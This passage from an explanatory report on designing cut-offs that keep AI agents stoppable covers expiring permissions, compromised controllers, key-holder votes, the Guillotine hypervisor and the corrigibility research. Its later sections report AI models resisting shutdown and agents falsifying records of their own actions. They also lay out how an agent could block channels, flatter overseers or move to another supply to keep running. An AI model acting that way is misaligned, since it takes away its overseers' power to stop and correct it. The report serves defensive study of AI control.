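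The second property avoids the weakness in Hemingway's switch, which lets an agent run if its flag is missing. Records can go missing in Marcus, for example, because it keeps its handover notes in memory, where a badly ordered refresh can silently erase them. The second property is safer, but it also means that a failure of the record store stops healthy agents.

The generation number matters most after a reset. Suppose the payment agent was running under generation 7 when the engineer stopped it, which changed the record to "off, 8". On Wednesday, after the repair, a manager changes the record to "on, 8". An hour later, a sub-agent that lost its connection on Monday reconnects and requests a renewal. Its permission carries the number 7, so the controller rejects the request. Without the number, the controller would check only whether the payment agent was allowed to run, and might renew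 the permission of a leftover copy that still had the fault.

Restoring a backup can also undo a stop. If the company's record store broke on Tuesday and someone restored Sunday's copy, the record would be "on, 7" again. The controller can catch this by separately storing the highest number it has read for each agent and treating any lower number as off.

Tokens with generation numbers still need expiry times, because a service that checks tokens without contacting anyone won't learn that the number has changed and will accept an old token until it expires. The problem is worse when the service belongs to another company. Reid and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably announce that a credential is no longer valid without a central provider in contact with everyone who might check it. Current systems instead make credentials expire quickly, which Reid and colleagues say works poorly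 for long-running agents.

### Circuit breakers that close themselves

The software pattern called a "circuit breaker" has no latch. A program counts its failed calls to another service. After, say, five failures in a row, the breaker opens and the program stops calling. After a delay of perhaps 30 seconds, the breaker lets one trial call through. If the call succeeds, the breaker closes and normal traffic resumes. If it fails, the delay starts again.

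The pattern gives an overloaded service time to recover without human intervention. In RCD terms, it is an auto-reclosing device. This makes it a poor way to keep an agent off. The breaker responds to errors, but a duplicate payment that the bank accepts counts as a success, so the breaker might never open. If something else opened it, a trial every 30 seconds would give the agent 2,880 chances a day to start again before anyone had looked for the cause.

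Reid and colleagues use the term differently, for any automated halt that limits the damage once activity crosses a threshold. They want halts that work across many companies' platforms, but no standards body has brought the operators together to build them, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for stopping other people's agents. Reid and colleagues' main model is the financial market, where a trading halt often ends after a fixed time, whereas a household circuit breaker stays off until someone switches it back on. Anyone buying a "circuit breaker" for AI agents should therefore ask what allows the agents to resume after a halt.

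### Who may press reset

In a factory, the worker who holds the key is the person a restart could injure, so they have a strong reason to check before removing the lock. The people an agent could harm usually don't hold the key. In the payment example, a restart could harm the suppliers and the bank, but the manager who can reset the agent may be under pressure to clear a backlog of invoices.

A company can get some of the lock's effect by letting whoever stopped the agent, or someone responsible for the systems it damaged, decide whether to restart it. The agent's own team would then have to explain the cause of the shutdown to a person who gains nothing from a quick restart. The record should name that person and state the cause and what has changed since. Software can require these fields to be filled in, but it can't verify that the problem has been fixed.

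The industrial rules also cover the key holder's absence. OSHA lets an employer remove a worker's lock only after checking that the worker is not on the site and making all reasonable efforts to contact them. The employer must also make sure the worker knows about the removal before the worker resumes work there. When shifts change, the outgoing workers transfer the protection to the incoming workers in an orderly way. An agent that someone stops on a Friday evening needs similar arrangements, or a colleague who finds it off on Saturday may assume it crashed and restart it.

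Before a machine starts again, OSHA requires a check that everyone is clear and a notice to affected workers that the locks are off. ISO requires a warning signal and a delayed start when the operator can't see every danger zone from the controls, or when there is no way to detect people in a danger zone or confirm that it is empty. The manager resetting a payment agent can't see everyone it affects either, so a message to the finance team an hour before the reset would give them time to object.

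Too many resets would make this checking worthless. Reid and colleagues warn that repeated approval requests wear down people's attention until they approve by reflex. In the earlier example of a controller with 105 five-minute outages a year, a company with 1,000 agents would face 105,000 resets a year, or almost 290 a day, and no one would investigate each of them.

The off record can avoid this. An outage stops the agents but leaves their records at "on", whereas a decision to stop an agent changes its record to "off". After an outage, one person can check the controller and release all the agents whose records are still "on", about two resets a week. The payment agent stays off, even if the controller fails and recovers several times before anyone repairs it. An auto-reclosing RCD has to distinguish a power cut from a leak in the same way.

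A named person's login can still be stolen. Requiring several people to agree to a reset makes a stolen login less useful, but it doesn't help if the intruder controls the system that counts their approvals.

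## What keeps an agent off when the controller is compromised?

Someone who breaks into an agent's controller can use it to keep issuing permissions without stealing the logins of the people who approve the agent's runs. An expiring permission stops the agent if the controller stops sending renewals, but it doesn't protect against false renewals, which carry the same valid signature as legitimate ones.

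### Silence and false permissions

Computer scientists distinguish machines that stop responding from machines that send false messages, and the second kind is much harder to guard against. A compromised controller can do either, depending on what the intruder wants:

| What goes wrong | What the cut-off receives | Result with an expiring permission |
|---|---|---|
| The controller crashes or loses its connection | Nothing | Agent stops |
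| An intruder wants the agent off | Nothing | Agent stops (a spurious trip) |
| The controller's output sticks | The same old message again and again | Agent stops, if the message has an expiry time and the cut-off's clock is right |
| An intruder wants the agent on | New permissions with valid signatures | Agent keeps running |
| The controller works, but its monitor gives it false data | New permissions with valid signatures | Agent keeps running |

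In the last case, nobody has tampered with the controller. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) adapts a safety engineering method that looks for causes of lost control in each part of a system: the controller, the process it controls, the sensors that inform it and the actuators that carry out its decisions. For an AI agent, the monitor is a sensor and the cut-off is an actuator, so a company that secures only the controller leaves the monitor and cut-off unprotected. The framework covers simple systems with a single controller, and Barrett and colleagues leave groups of agents for later work.

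An agent will stay off despite false permissions only if its off state depends on something the controller doesn't command. An active RCD works this way, since whoever controls the electricity supply can open its contacts but can't close them.

### Intruders in a safety system

In 2017, intruders took over safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These computers shut the plant down in an emergency and are separate from the ones that run it. According to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022), the intruders moved from the plant's office network to its operating network and then to the safety system, where they installed the Triton malware. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

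The first sign of trouble came in June, when the intruders knocked an emergency shutdown system offline. Incident responder Julian Gutmanis says in Dark Reading's *Triton/Trisis Attacks Another Victim* that the plant mistook this for a mechanical problem. The intruders stayed in the network for another two months.

In August, several safety controllers detected an anomaly and the plant shut down automatically. The security company FireEye investigated and found that the code on the controllers' redundant processors had failed a validation check, as quoted in CRN's *Safety Concerns Emerge From Triton Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems*. The FBI traces the anomaly to bugs in the malware.

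Chemical Processing's *What Happens When Malware Targets Process Safety Systems?* says the controller behaved as it was supposed to, even though intruders had breached it. That is fair, but the comparison between its processors found a disagreement only because the intruders had made a mistake. According to Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON ICS Malware Is Bold and Important*, FireEye had moderate confidence that the intruders shut the plant down by accident while developing the ability to cause physical damage. If every processor had run the same false code without errors, the comparison would have found nothing.

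The plant could then have kept running with no working protection. The FBI writes that Triton gave the intruders complete remote control of the safety system, which could have led to serious damage and deaths if the plant had become unsafe. The US Justice Department, quoted in TechTarget's *US indicts Russian nationals for critical infrastructure attacks*, alleges that the conspirators designed the malware to stop the safety systems from working.

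ICS-CERT's *HatMan* (2017), a US government analysis that uses another name for the malware, notes, however, that safety systems don't run the process, so disabling one won't make a working plant malfunction. The danger is greatest when someone attacks the process at the same time. But the process can also fail by accident while the safety system is disabled. In the earlier storage-tank example, an intruder who disabled the protection and did nothing else would make the tank overfill once in ten years instead of once in 2,300.

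False renewals similarly do no harm until the agent misbehaves and the people in charge can't stop it. They may not even know they have lost control, since they would normally check the controller to find out. WaterISAC, a security organisation for water utilities, relays Gutmanis's recollection of working at the plant after its restart: "We knew that we couldn't rely on the integrity of the safety systems."

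The misreading in June is also a reason for companies to find the cause of a seemingly spurious trip before restarting. An unexplained shutdown may be a fault or the only visible trace of an intruder, and restarting too soon gives any intruder more time. After the August attack, the FBI says, the intruders got into a file server again to find out how the plant had responded. A company that investigates a shutdown should therefore keep its notes somewhere intruders can't reach from the compromised network.

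### The key in the cabinet

Each safety controller had a physical key switch that should have made remote reprogramming impossible. ICS-CERT explains that nobody can program the controller while the key is set to "RUN" or "REMOTE". Someone has to turn the key to "PROGRAM" at the cabinet first.

According to Darknet Diaries, a podcast about hacking, someone had left six controllers in "PROGRAM" mode. One reason suggested on the podcast is that the controllers may have been a ten-minute walk from the control room, and anyone who turned the key back would have to make the trip again before the next change. ICS-CERT acknowledges that some plants have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often.

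After the attack, official advice focused on the habit of leaving controllers in "Program" mode. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2017) passed on the manufacturer's instruction never to do so. The FBI recommends regular audits of the physical keys and an alarm on the operators' screens whenever a switch is set to "Program".

An alarm still depends on someone responding to it. A designer could apply the RCD's principle to the key itself by adding a spring that returns it to "RUN" when the technician lets go, or a timer that returns it after half an hour. Permission to reprogram would then expire, as permission to run does, and a technician who forgot to turn the key back would not leave the controller open to reprogramming indefinitely.

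For AI agents, the equivalent is a button or key on the cut-off that someone has to use in person before a stopped agent can run again. A remote intruder can't operate it, whatever else they control. A company with 1,000 agents in several data centres couldn't send someone for every reset, so it might require a physical reset only for its most dangerous agents and for any restart after a suspected break-in.

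### What the cut-off should decide for itself

A physical reset won't help if the controller can rewrite the cut-off's software. The cut-off therefore needs its own computer and administrators, and the controller should have no access to it except to deliver permissions. The FBI similarly advises industrial plants to put safety systems on isolated networks and to use a one-way gateway for applications that need to read data from them.

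The cut-off should also check each valid permission against its own limits. In the design described earlier, the controller chooses the expiry time. A captured controller could issue a permission that lasts ten years, and the agent would keep running long after the company had removed the intruder and repaired the controller. The cut-off should therefore have its own maximum term, say 60 seconds, and reject anything longer. It should also store a list of the supplies each agent may ever use, so that a captured controller can't add the bank account to a calendar agent's permission.

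These limits confine the damage but don't end it, because the controller can keep renewing the agent's permission every 60 seconds for as long as the intruder stays. The cut-off needs a second holding signal from people whose approval the controller can't forge. They might authorise an agent for eight hours at a time, with the controller issuing short permissions within that period. The agent could act only while both signals were valid. If an intruder took over the controller just after the people had signed, and nobody noticed, the agent could run for up to eight hours instead of indefinitely.

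### How to reject an old "run"

A fault can produce a false "run" signal even without an intruder. If "run" is a steady voltage on a wire, an output stuck at that voltage looks the same as one from a healthy controller. Engineers can avoid this by making "run" a signal that keeps changing. For example, the controller can send pulses through a transformer, which passes a changing current but blocks a steady one. If the controller's output sticks on or off, no signal gets through and the equipment stops.

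Pulses prove only that something is still producing them. A timer routine can keep sending pulses after the main program has frozen, and anyone who can record the pulses can play them back. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security warns that industrial communication protocols often lack checks to prevent replayed and counterfeit messages.

A permission with an expiry time resists replay as long as the cut-off's clock is right. But many computers set their clocks over a network, and if someone sets the clock back an hour, the permissions from an hour ago become valid again. A fresh challenge removes this weakness, and both Petrie's chip licences and the 5G design of Rajaraman and colleagues use one. For an agent, it could work as follows:

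1. The cut-off generates a random number, starts a timer and sends the number to the controller.
2. The controller decides whether the agent may continue. If so, it signs a permission containing the number and the agent's name.
3. The cut-off checks the signature and confirms that the number is the one it sent most recently.
4. The permission lasts for 60 seconds from the start of the timer, whenever the reply arrives.

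The term starts when the cut-off sends the challenge, so an intruder who delays a reply gains no extra time. The clocks in the cut-off and the controller also no longer have to match, although the cut-off's timer must still run at the right speed.

The random number has to be long. An agent that renews every 12 seconds produces 7,200 replies a day. With four-digit numbers, one day's replies would cover about 51 per cent of the 10,000 possibilities, so an intruder who had recorded them could answer roughly half of the next day's challenges. With a 128-bit number, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, the chance that one of that day's recorded replies fits the next challenge is about 1 in 5 × 10³⁴.

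A correctly signed reply to a fresh challenge shows that the reply is new and that its sender could use the signing key. If an intruder takes over a controller that holds its own key, the intruder's false replies will pass the same check.

### Where to keep the signing keys

ICS-CERT reports that later models of the safety controllers in the Triton case require a digital signature before they accept new programming, but that the signing certificates are on the programming workstation. Someone who had taken over the workstation could therefore sign their own code. ICS-CERT calls the signature requirement a stop-gap at best.

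A company can instead keep the key in a hardware security module, a small tamper-resistant computer that signs messages without revealing the key. If the controller only has access to the module, an intruder can have the module sign false permissions during the break-in but can't steal the key and keep signing afterwards. Theft of the key would be worse, because the intruder could sign permissions from anywhere until every cut-off had received a new key to check signatures against.

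A module that signs whatever the controller sends it gives no protection during the break-in. The module needs a rule that the controller can't change, such as signing an eight-hour authorisation only after enough people have approved it with their own keys.

### Five key-holders

Suppose five people at a company each hold a signing key. Three of them must sign to authorise an agent for the next eight hours, and any one of them can stop it. Each person keeps their key on a separate device. The cut-off counts the signatures itself, because a compromised controller could report three approvals that nobody gave.

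The unequal numbers make stopping easier than running. They also mean that different failures require different numbers of people:

| Failure | Fewest people it takes |
|---|---|
| The agent runs when it should be off, and nobody else intervenes | Three corrupted |
| The agent runs although the honest holders want it off | Three corrupted, with the other two absent or unable to get a stop order through |
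| The agent stops when it should be running | One corrupted, or three absent |

A corrupted holder is one whose key is used against the company because a thief has copied it, the holder has taken a bribe or the agent has persuaded the holder to help. Two corrupted holders can't keep the agent on, even if the other three are asleep, because two signatures aren't enough. If three holders are absent, the agent stops without anyone having to act, so the signatures are a true holding signal.

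If *r* of *n* holders must sign, then *r* corrupted holders can keep the agent running, and *n* − *r* + 1 absences will stop it. With five holders and four required signatures, four corrupted holders can keep the agent on, but two absences turn it off. If all five must sign, one holder's illness is enough to turn it off. The two thresholds always add up to *n* + 1, so requiring one more signature protects against one more corrupted holder but allows one fewer absence.

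Any single holder can stop the agent, but this stop is energise-to-trip, meaning it works only if the order arrives. If the order went through the controller, an intruder there could discard it while forwarding the authorisation from the three corrupted holders. Each holder should therefore have a separate route to the cut-off. Even if every route is blocked, the agent stops when its eight hours run out, unless three holders sign again.

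The company also has to choose how many holders must sign to undo a stop. If three were enough, three corrupted holders could switch the agent back on each time an honest colleague stopped it. Requiring four prevents this, because the two honest holders can refuse to sign. But a legitimate restart is then delayed whenever two holders are absent.

One corrupted holder can also stop the agent as often as they like. The company can discourage this by recording who gives each stop order and letting the other four withdraw a holder's key. Whether the company can accept such interruptions depends on the agent's work.

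None of these numbers helps if honest people sign because they have false information. A captured controller could show all five holders the same reassuring report, and the agent would keep running even though nobody had been corrupted. At least some of the holders should check a source that the controller can't alter, such as the bank's own record of what the agent has paid. As with resets, people who sign too often may stop checking. If three people had to approve every 12-second renewal by hand, they would need to sign a total of 21,600 times a day, and they would soon write a program to do it. Eight-hour authorisations would require only nine signatures a day.

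### A cut-off small enough to verify

All of these rules depend on the cut-off's software, and a bug there could let an agent through without valid permission. Testing can't rule this out, because there are too many possible messages to try. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program does what its specification requires for every possible input.

The proof is easier if the program is small. Suppose the cut-off checks five things before it lets an action through:

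- whether the signatures are valid
- whether the permission answers the latest challenge
- whether time remains
- whether its two clocks agree
- whether the off record reads "on", "off" or is missing.

The first four have two possible answers each and the last has three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 48 combinations. Only one of them should let the action through, and a person could check the list in an afternoon. It is harder to prove that the code follows the list even when someone sends a badly formed message or two messages arrive at once.

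*Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025), a proposal for confining dangerous AI models, calls for this kind of proof. It cites seL4 and mC2, two small pieces of system software whose developers proved that they have no memory errors and that their functions always finish. The paper describes such proofs as notoriously labour-intensive, but worthwhile for a system that might have to contain an existential threat.

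A proof covers only the properties written into the specification. If the specification doesn't limit how long a permission lasts, a fully verified cut-off will accept one that lasts ten years. A proof about software also can't prevent a broken clock, a stolen key or a cable run around the cut-off. But it does remove one cause of failure that redundancy doesn't, since two copies of the same program contain the same bug.

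### Guillotine

Guillotine is the closest published AI design to the arrangement described here. It is a hypervisor, a system that runs other software in a sealed environment and controls that software's access to the hardware. Mickens, Radway and Netravali presented it in a paper for a 2025 workshop on operating systems.

In an ordinary computer, the hypervisor and the software it supervises share processors and memory. Guillotine gives them separate ones. The AI model runs on "model cores", which have no wiring to the hypervisor's memory. The model can use the network, a disk or a graphics chip only by leaving a request in a shared area of memory. A separate "hypervisor core" examines the request and carries it out if it seems reasonable. Hypervisor cores can also pause the model, inspect its memory or cut its power.

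People manage the system from a control console, which has its own wiring to the hypervisor cores. The console can place the model at any of six isolation levels:

| Level | What Guillotine does | What it takes to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Lets the model communicate through supervised channels | – |
| Probation | Restricts the model's inputs or outputs, or records more of its activity | A vote |
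| Severed | Blocks all the model's channels, but keeps its processors on so that people can examine it | A vote |
| Offline | Powers down every processor and physically disconnects the cables | A vote, then reconnection |
| Decapitation | Does the same, but damages the cables | A vote, then new cables |
| Immolation | Destroys the processors, cables and surrounding equipment, for instance by fire or flooding | Nothing can restore it |

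Seven administrators share authority over the console. At least three must agree to move to a stricter level and at least five to move to a less strict one, and a hardware security module enforces the five-person rule. By the formula above, five corrupted administrators could relax the restrictions, and three absent ones would prevent anyone from relaxing them. Requiring three people to tighten the restrictions makes sabotage harder than in the five-holder example, where one person can stop the agent. It can also delay the response to an emergency, because an administrator who notices a problem alone must get two colleagues to agree.

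The software hypervisor, too, can move the model to a stricter level by itself but never to a less strict one. If it fails one of its own internal checks, it restarts in the offline level. Someone who compromised this software could therefore use its official authority to stop the model but not to release it.

The hypervisor cores and the console also send each other regular heartbeats. If either side misses one, the system goes offline, and it takes five votes to bring it back. This is very close to an active RCD, with a holding signal that runs in both directions. A one-way signal would stop the model if the console failed. The return signal also stops it if the console still works but has lost contact with the cores.

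But the console sends the heartbeat automatically, and the design doesn't tie it to a vote. If all seven administrators went home for a month, the heartbeats would continue and the model would keep running. A compromised console could also keep sending them. The heartbeat protects against a lost signal, and for other failures Guillotine relies on its voting rules, the misbehaviour detector and the hypervisor's power to tighten restrictions. Mickens and colleagues treat the detector as trusted but don't specify how it works. If the heartbeat were replaced with a signed authorisation that expired unless several administrators renewed it, the model would stop in their absence.

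The offline level also needs a mechanism to disconnect the cables, which the paper leaves to the engineers. A motor that needs power and a command from the console would make this step energise-to-trip. A spring held back by an electromagnet could instead pull the connectors apart as soon as the heartbeat stopped.

Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or test. Some of the components exist separately, including the verified system software and security modules that require several people's approval, but the full design would need new processors. They acknowledge that the design would raise the cost of running a model, and suggest that laws could either require it for models that pose systemic risks or reduce the legal liability of companies that use it. The paper gives no figures for cost, speed or false alarms. A test of the heartbeat alone would be useful, because going offline after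 a single missed message risks frequent false trips.

### If someone could forge the signatures

Fresh challenges, separate keys and votes among key-holders all depend on digital signatures. Someone who could forge these signatures could answer every challenge and sign for all five key-holders without corrupting any of them. A flaw in the signature method that allowed forgery would therefore defeat all three defences at once, even though they otherwise look independent.

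This concern became more pressing in December 2026. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at both companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to the statement, the weaknesses are not an immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards from the US standards agency NIST, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. The companies are withholding their methods.

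Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and related to algorithms now in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Its chief technology officer wouldn't identify the algorithms, so the public doesn't know whether they include signature methods. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the US National Security Agency (NSA) has told operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several methods, including some widely used to sign software. The NSA doesn't say in its guidance that anyone has broken them.

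Given these announcements, anyone designing a cut-off now should use the post-quantum standards from the start, although nothing in them shows that an intruder could forge a run permission today. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, with critical systems earlier. A controller that can stop AI agents surely belongs in the critical group. The US government's deadline for moving the signatures on its most important systems is 2031.

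The NSA warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read once they can break the encryption. Replacing the encryption later won't protect data they have already collected. Short-lived run permissions don't have this problem, because old ones are useless to a forger, who needs a valid signature on a new one. A company is therefore safe if it replaces the signature method before someone breaks it.

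A cut-off built into hardware may be hard to replace. Otto (2026) writes in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that the NSA, in its advisory, treats the ability to replace an algorithm as no less important than its strength, and tells organisations to deal with equipment they can't update. If the licence-checking circuits in Petrie's chip could handle only one kind of signature and someone learned to forge it, the owner could license the chip without the authority, and the only full remedy would be a new chip.

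The new standards could also weaken with time. In separate research, Anthropic found a theoretical attack on the mathematics behind two of them, including the signature standard ML-DSA. The attack has no practical use now, but Otto quotes the company as "somewhat less confident" in that mathematics over the long run. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how an AI model helped researchers significantly weaken HAWK, a signature scheme designed for the post-quantum era, though no production system was at risk. *Cryptographic agility* (2026), from the UK's NCSC, therefore recommends that organisations plan for changing algorithms as part of the move to the new standards.

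A cut-off could require two signatures on every permission, each based on different mathematics, so that a forger would have to break both. One could be ML-DSA, which relies on lattices. The other could use a method, also standardised by NIST, that relies on hash functions, which scramble data irreversibly. If researchers found a flaw in one, the other would protect the agents while engineers replaced the flawed one, and nobody would have to choose between shutting down every agent and accepting permissions that might be forged.

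However, the ability to replace an algorithm gives attackers another way in. Anyone who can update the cut-off's signature check can install one that accepts anything, as the intruders tried to do with the safety controllers' code in 2017. An update should therefore require at least as many key-holders as a reset, and someone at the cabinet to turn a key.

An agent can be stopped without relying on signatures. A hard-wired button beside the cut-off can break the circuit that carries the holding signal, and an attacker cannot close that circuit remotely, even if a mathematical advance makes the signatures forgeable.

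## Does the rule hold for an agent that acts to keep running?

If the RCD on a lawnmower's plug trips, the mower can't hold the contacts together, persuade its owner to press reset or find another socket. An AI agent may be able to do the equivalent of all three, and this is the largest difference from the electrical case. Researchers who tested AI models in 2025 and 2026 found that some models sometimes ignored or interfered with attempts to shut them down (for example, Zhang, Li and colleagues, *SurvAIval*, 2026; Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, *ShutdownMod*, 2026).

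An agent can act to keep running even without a survival instinct. It can't finish its task while it is off, so staying on helps with almost any task. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Since 2015, researchers have looked for ways to design an agent without this incentive.

### Corrigibility

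Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an AI system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. As a small test case, they consider an agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down when someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
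4. Any agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it does its job.

An obvious design gives the agent its ordinary score while the button is unpressed and a fixed reward for shutting down once someone presses it. Soares and colleagues prove that this reward can be too low or too high. Suppose the agent's job is worth 8 points and there is a 50 per cent chance that someone will press the button. By doing the job slightly worse, so that it is worth only 7, the agent can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent. Its expected scores are:

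| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Make a press less likely | Make a press more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | **6.5** | 2.5 |
| 8 | **8** | 7.1 | 7.9 |
| 20 | 14 | 8.3 | **18.7** |

The agent leaves the button alone only in the middle row, where shutting down is worth as much as working. The designer would have to keep the two equal as the value of the work changed. An agent indifferent to the button also has no reason to repair it if it breaks. Soares and colleagues found no design that met all five requirements.

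Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, reply that designers could use the bottom row by giving an AI the goal of being shut down. If it found a way to escape human control, it would press its own off button instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues had warned that an agent unable to reach its button might do harm on purpose to make people press it, a problem Goldstein and Robinson consider less serious than it looks. Conitzer also worries that, before shutting down, the AI might launch other powerful AI systems to make sure its shutdown succeeds.

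### Safe interruptibility

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) studied what an agent learns from being interrupted. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns to repeat those that earn a reward. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of simple test environments, includes one where the agent's direct route to its goal crosses a tile that stops it half the time. A button elsewhere disables the interruption. If reaching the goal earned 10 points and the detour to the button lost 2, the direct route would average 5 points and the detour 8, so the agent would learn to disable its off switch.

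*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) restates Orseau and Armstrong's definition of a safely interruptible agent as one that, despite interruptions, eventually learns the behaviour that would be best without them. Whether an agent meets this definition depends on its learning method. Q-learning calculates the value of each action as if the best available action will follow, whatever actually follows, so a brief human takeover doesn't lower the value of the preceding action. Methods such as policy gradient learn from what actually happened, including the interruption, and *AI Safety Gridworlds* lists them as not safely interruptible unless modified.

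This result doesn't carry over well to run permissions. It assumes that an interruption replaces the agent's action with another, but an expired permission stops the agent. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) points out that an agent earns less reward if a trial ends early, and proposes moving an interrupted agent into a simulation where it seems to keep earning it. Developers also mostly train language-model agents with policy-gradient methods. These agents don't need to learn from past interruptions, because they can read about a planned shutdown in an email and work out how it would affect the task.

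### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent that has a reason to keep its off switch working. The agent aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain what that is. When considering an action, it can act immediately without consulting the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person decide.

Suppose the agent thinks the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4.

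- Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.
- Switching off is worth 0.
- Deferring to a person who never errs is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because the person allows the good action and stops the bad one.

The agent gains 4 points by deferring, since the person knows something that it doesn't. But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, they allow a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*:

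**value of deferring = 0.6 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.4 × 10 × e = 6 − 10e**

This is more than 2 only when *e* is below 0.4. If the person is less reliable than that, the agent does better by its own estimate if it bypasses them.

The limit of 0.4 equals the agent's own estimate of the chance that the action is bad. This holds whenever the two outcomes are equally large and the agent thinks the action is more likely good than bad. A more confident agent therefore tolerates fewer human mistakes:

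| Agent's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless person | Highest error rate at which it still defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the car can judge what to do and the toddler can't. The same reasoning is dangerous in an agent that is equally confident but wrong.

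*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also includes a penalty for deferring in its version. If that penalty were 1 point in the example, the agent would defer only while *e* was below 0.3. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) makes a more basic objection. The agent defers because it expects to learn from the person's decision, but some agents might not value learning. Others might value it and still be unsure that they would learn what people actually want.

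### The shutdown problem

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to prevent or cause the press, even when this has downsides for them. Most of the conditions are ordinary rules of consistent choice, such as ranking A above C if the agent ranks A above B and B above C. Another is that the agent cares only about what happens after it tampers with the button, not about the tampering itself. If such an agent expects better results with the button unpressed, it will reliably try to prevent the press.

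Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that the theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. Thorstad's dog, for example, would rather eat something disgusting off the pavement than leave it, but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that carrying on would do harm, and this evidence can be strong. With the off-switch game's numbers, 60 of 100 actions are good and 40 are bad. A person who errs 10 per cent of the time stops 6 of the good ones and 36 of the bad ones, so 36 of the 42 stops are justified. The request lowers the value of acting to the agent from 2 to about −7, so an agent that cares about the person should stop.

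Much of the argument depends on the last condition. Thorstad accepts that an agent with little concern for people wouldn't be moved, but argues that anyone who expects such agents has to defend that assumption separately. An agent that sometimes disobeys is still very different from one that causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. Thorstad writes of the dog that "he will not eat me". But this reply is about catastrophes, so it is less reassuring for a company whose agent puts finishing a batch of payments ahead of a routine request to stop.

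Thornley's solution is to train agents to have no preference between runs of different lengths, so they gain nothing by extending a run. Thorstad objects that this makes them less useful. In one simple game, an agent can press a button to lengthen its run from two moves to five and collect more coins. A fully neutral agent presses it only half the time, however many coins the longer run offers.

### What an expiring permission changes

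All these proposals depend on what the agent prefers. An expiring permission changes what the agent can gain by acting on its preferences, without changing the preferences themselves.

Suppose continuing to run is worth 10 points to an agent, and there is a 70 per cent chance that people will let it continue. The agent can block the channel between the controller and the cut-off, which takes 1 point off its total. It can instead influence the people who decide, for example with a flattering report, which also takes off 1 point but raises the chance to 95 per cent. Or it can move to a computer that the controller doesn't cover, which takes off 2 points.

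| Agent's choice | With a stop command | With an expiring permission |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the decision to people | 7 | 7 |
| Block the channel | **9** | −1 |
| Influence the people who decide | 8.5 | **8.5** |
| Find another supply | 8 | 8 |

With a stop command, an agent that acts to keep running does best by blocking the channel, because the command then never arrives. With a permission that expires unless renewed, blocking is its worst choice, because it shuts down when no renewal arrives. It therefore has a reason to keep the channel working. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) looks for preferences under which blocking a shutdown is never the best choice. An expiring permission achieves this for one kind of blocking without changing the agent's preferences. But the agent still has an incentive to keep running, and its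 best choice is now to influence whoever renews the permission.

Zhang and colleagues have some evidence on how much the default matters. When the agent had to take a step itself for a shutdown or similar change to happen, models resisted in 30 per cent of runs, and in 82 per cent of those the change didn't happen. When the change would happen unless the agent intervened, models resisted in 35 per cent of runs but prevented the change in fewer than half of those. The share of all runs in which resistance succeeded fell from 24 per cent to under 18. In these tests the agent could still cancel the scheduled change, which a cut-off outside its reach should prevent.

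What happens to an agent when it is switched off also matters. When Zhang and colleagues replaced permanent deletion with a restricted mode, agents successfully resisted in 12 per cent of runs, down from 24, although the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the most resistant models, barely changed. A company can therefore keep a stopped agent's files and settings, much as a tripped RCD leaves the hedge trimmer undamaged, and decide later what to erase.

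### Influencing whoever renews

A controller that renews permissions relies on information about the agent, which the agent may be able to change. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, examined records from the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. At least 20 per cent of the agents in their sample showed a clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators evaluated contained some successful falsification, all of it small in scale.

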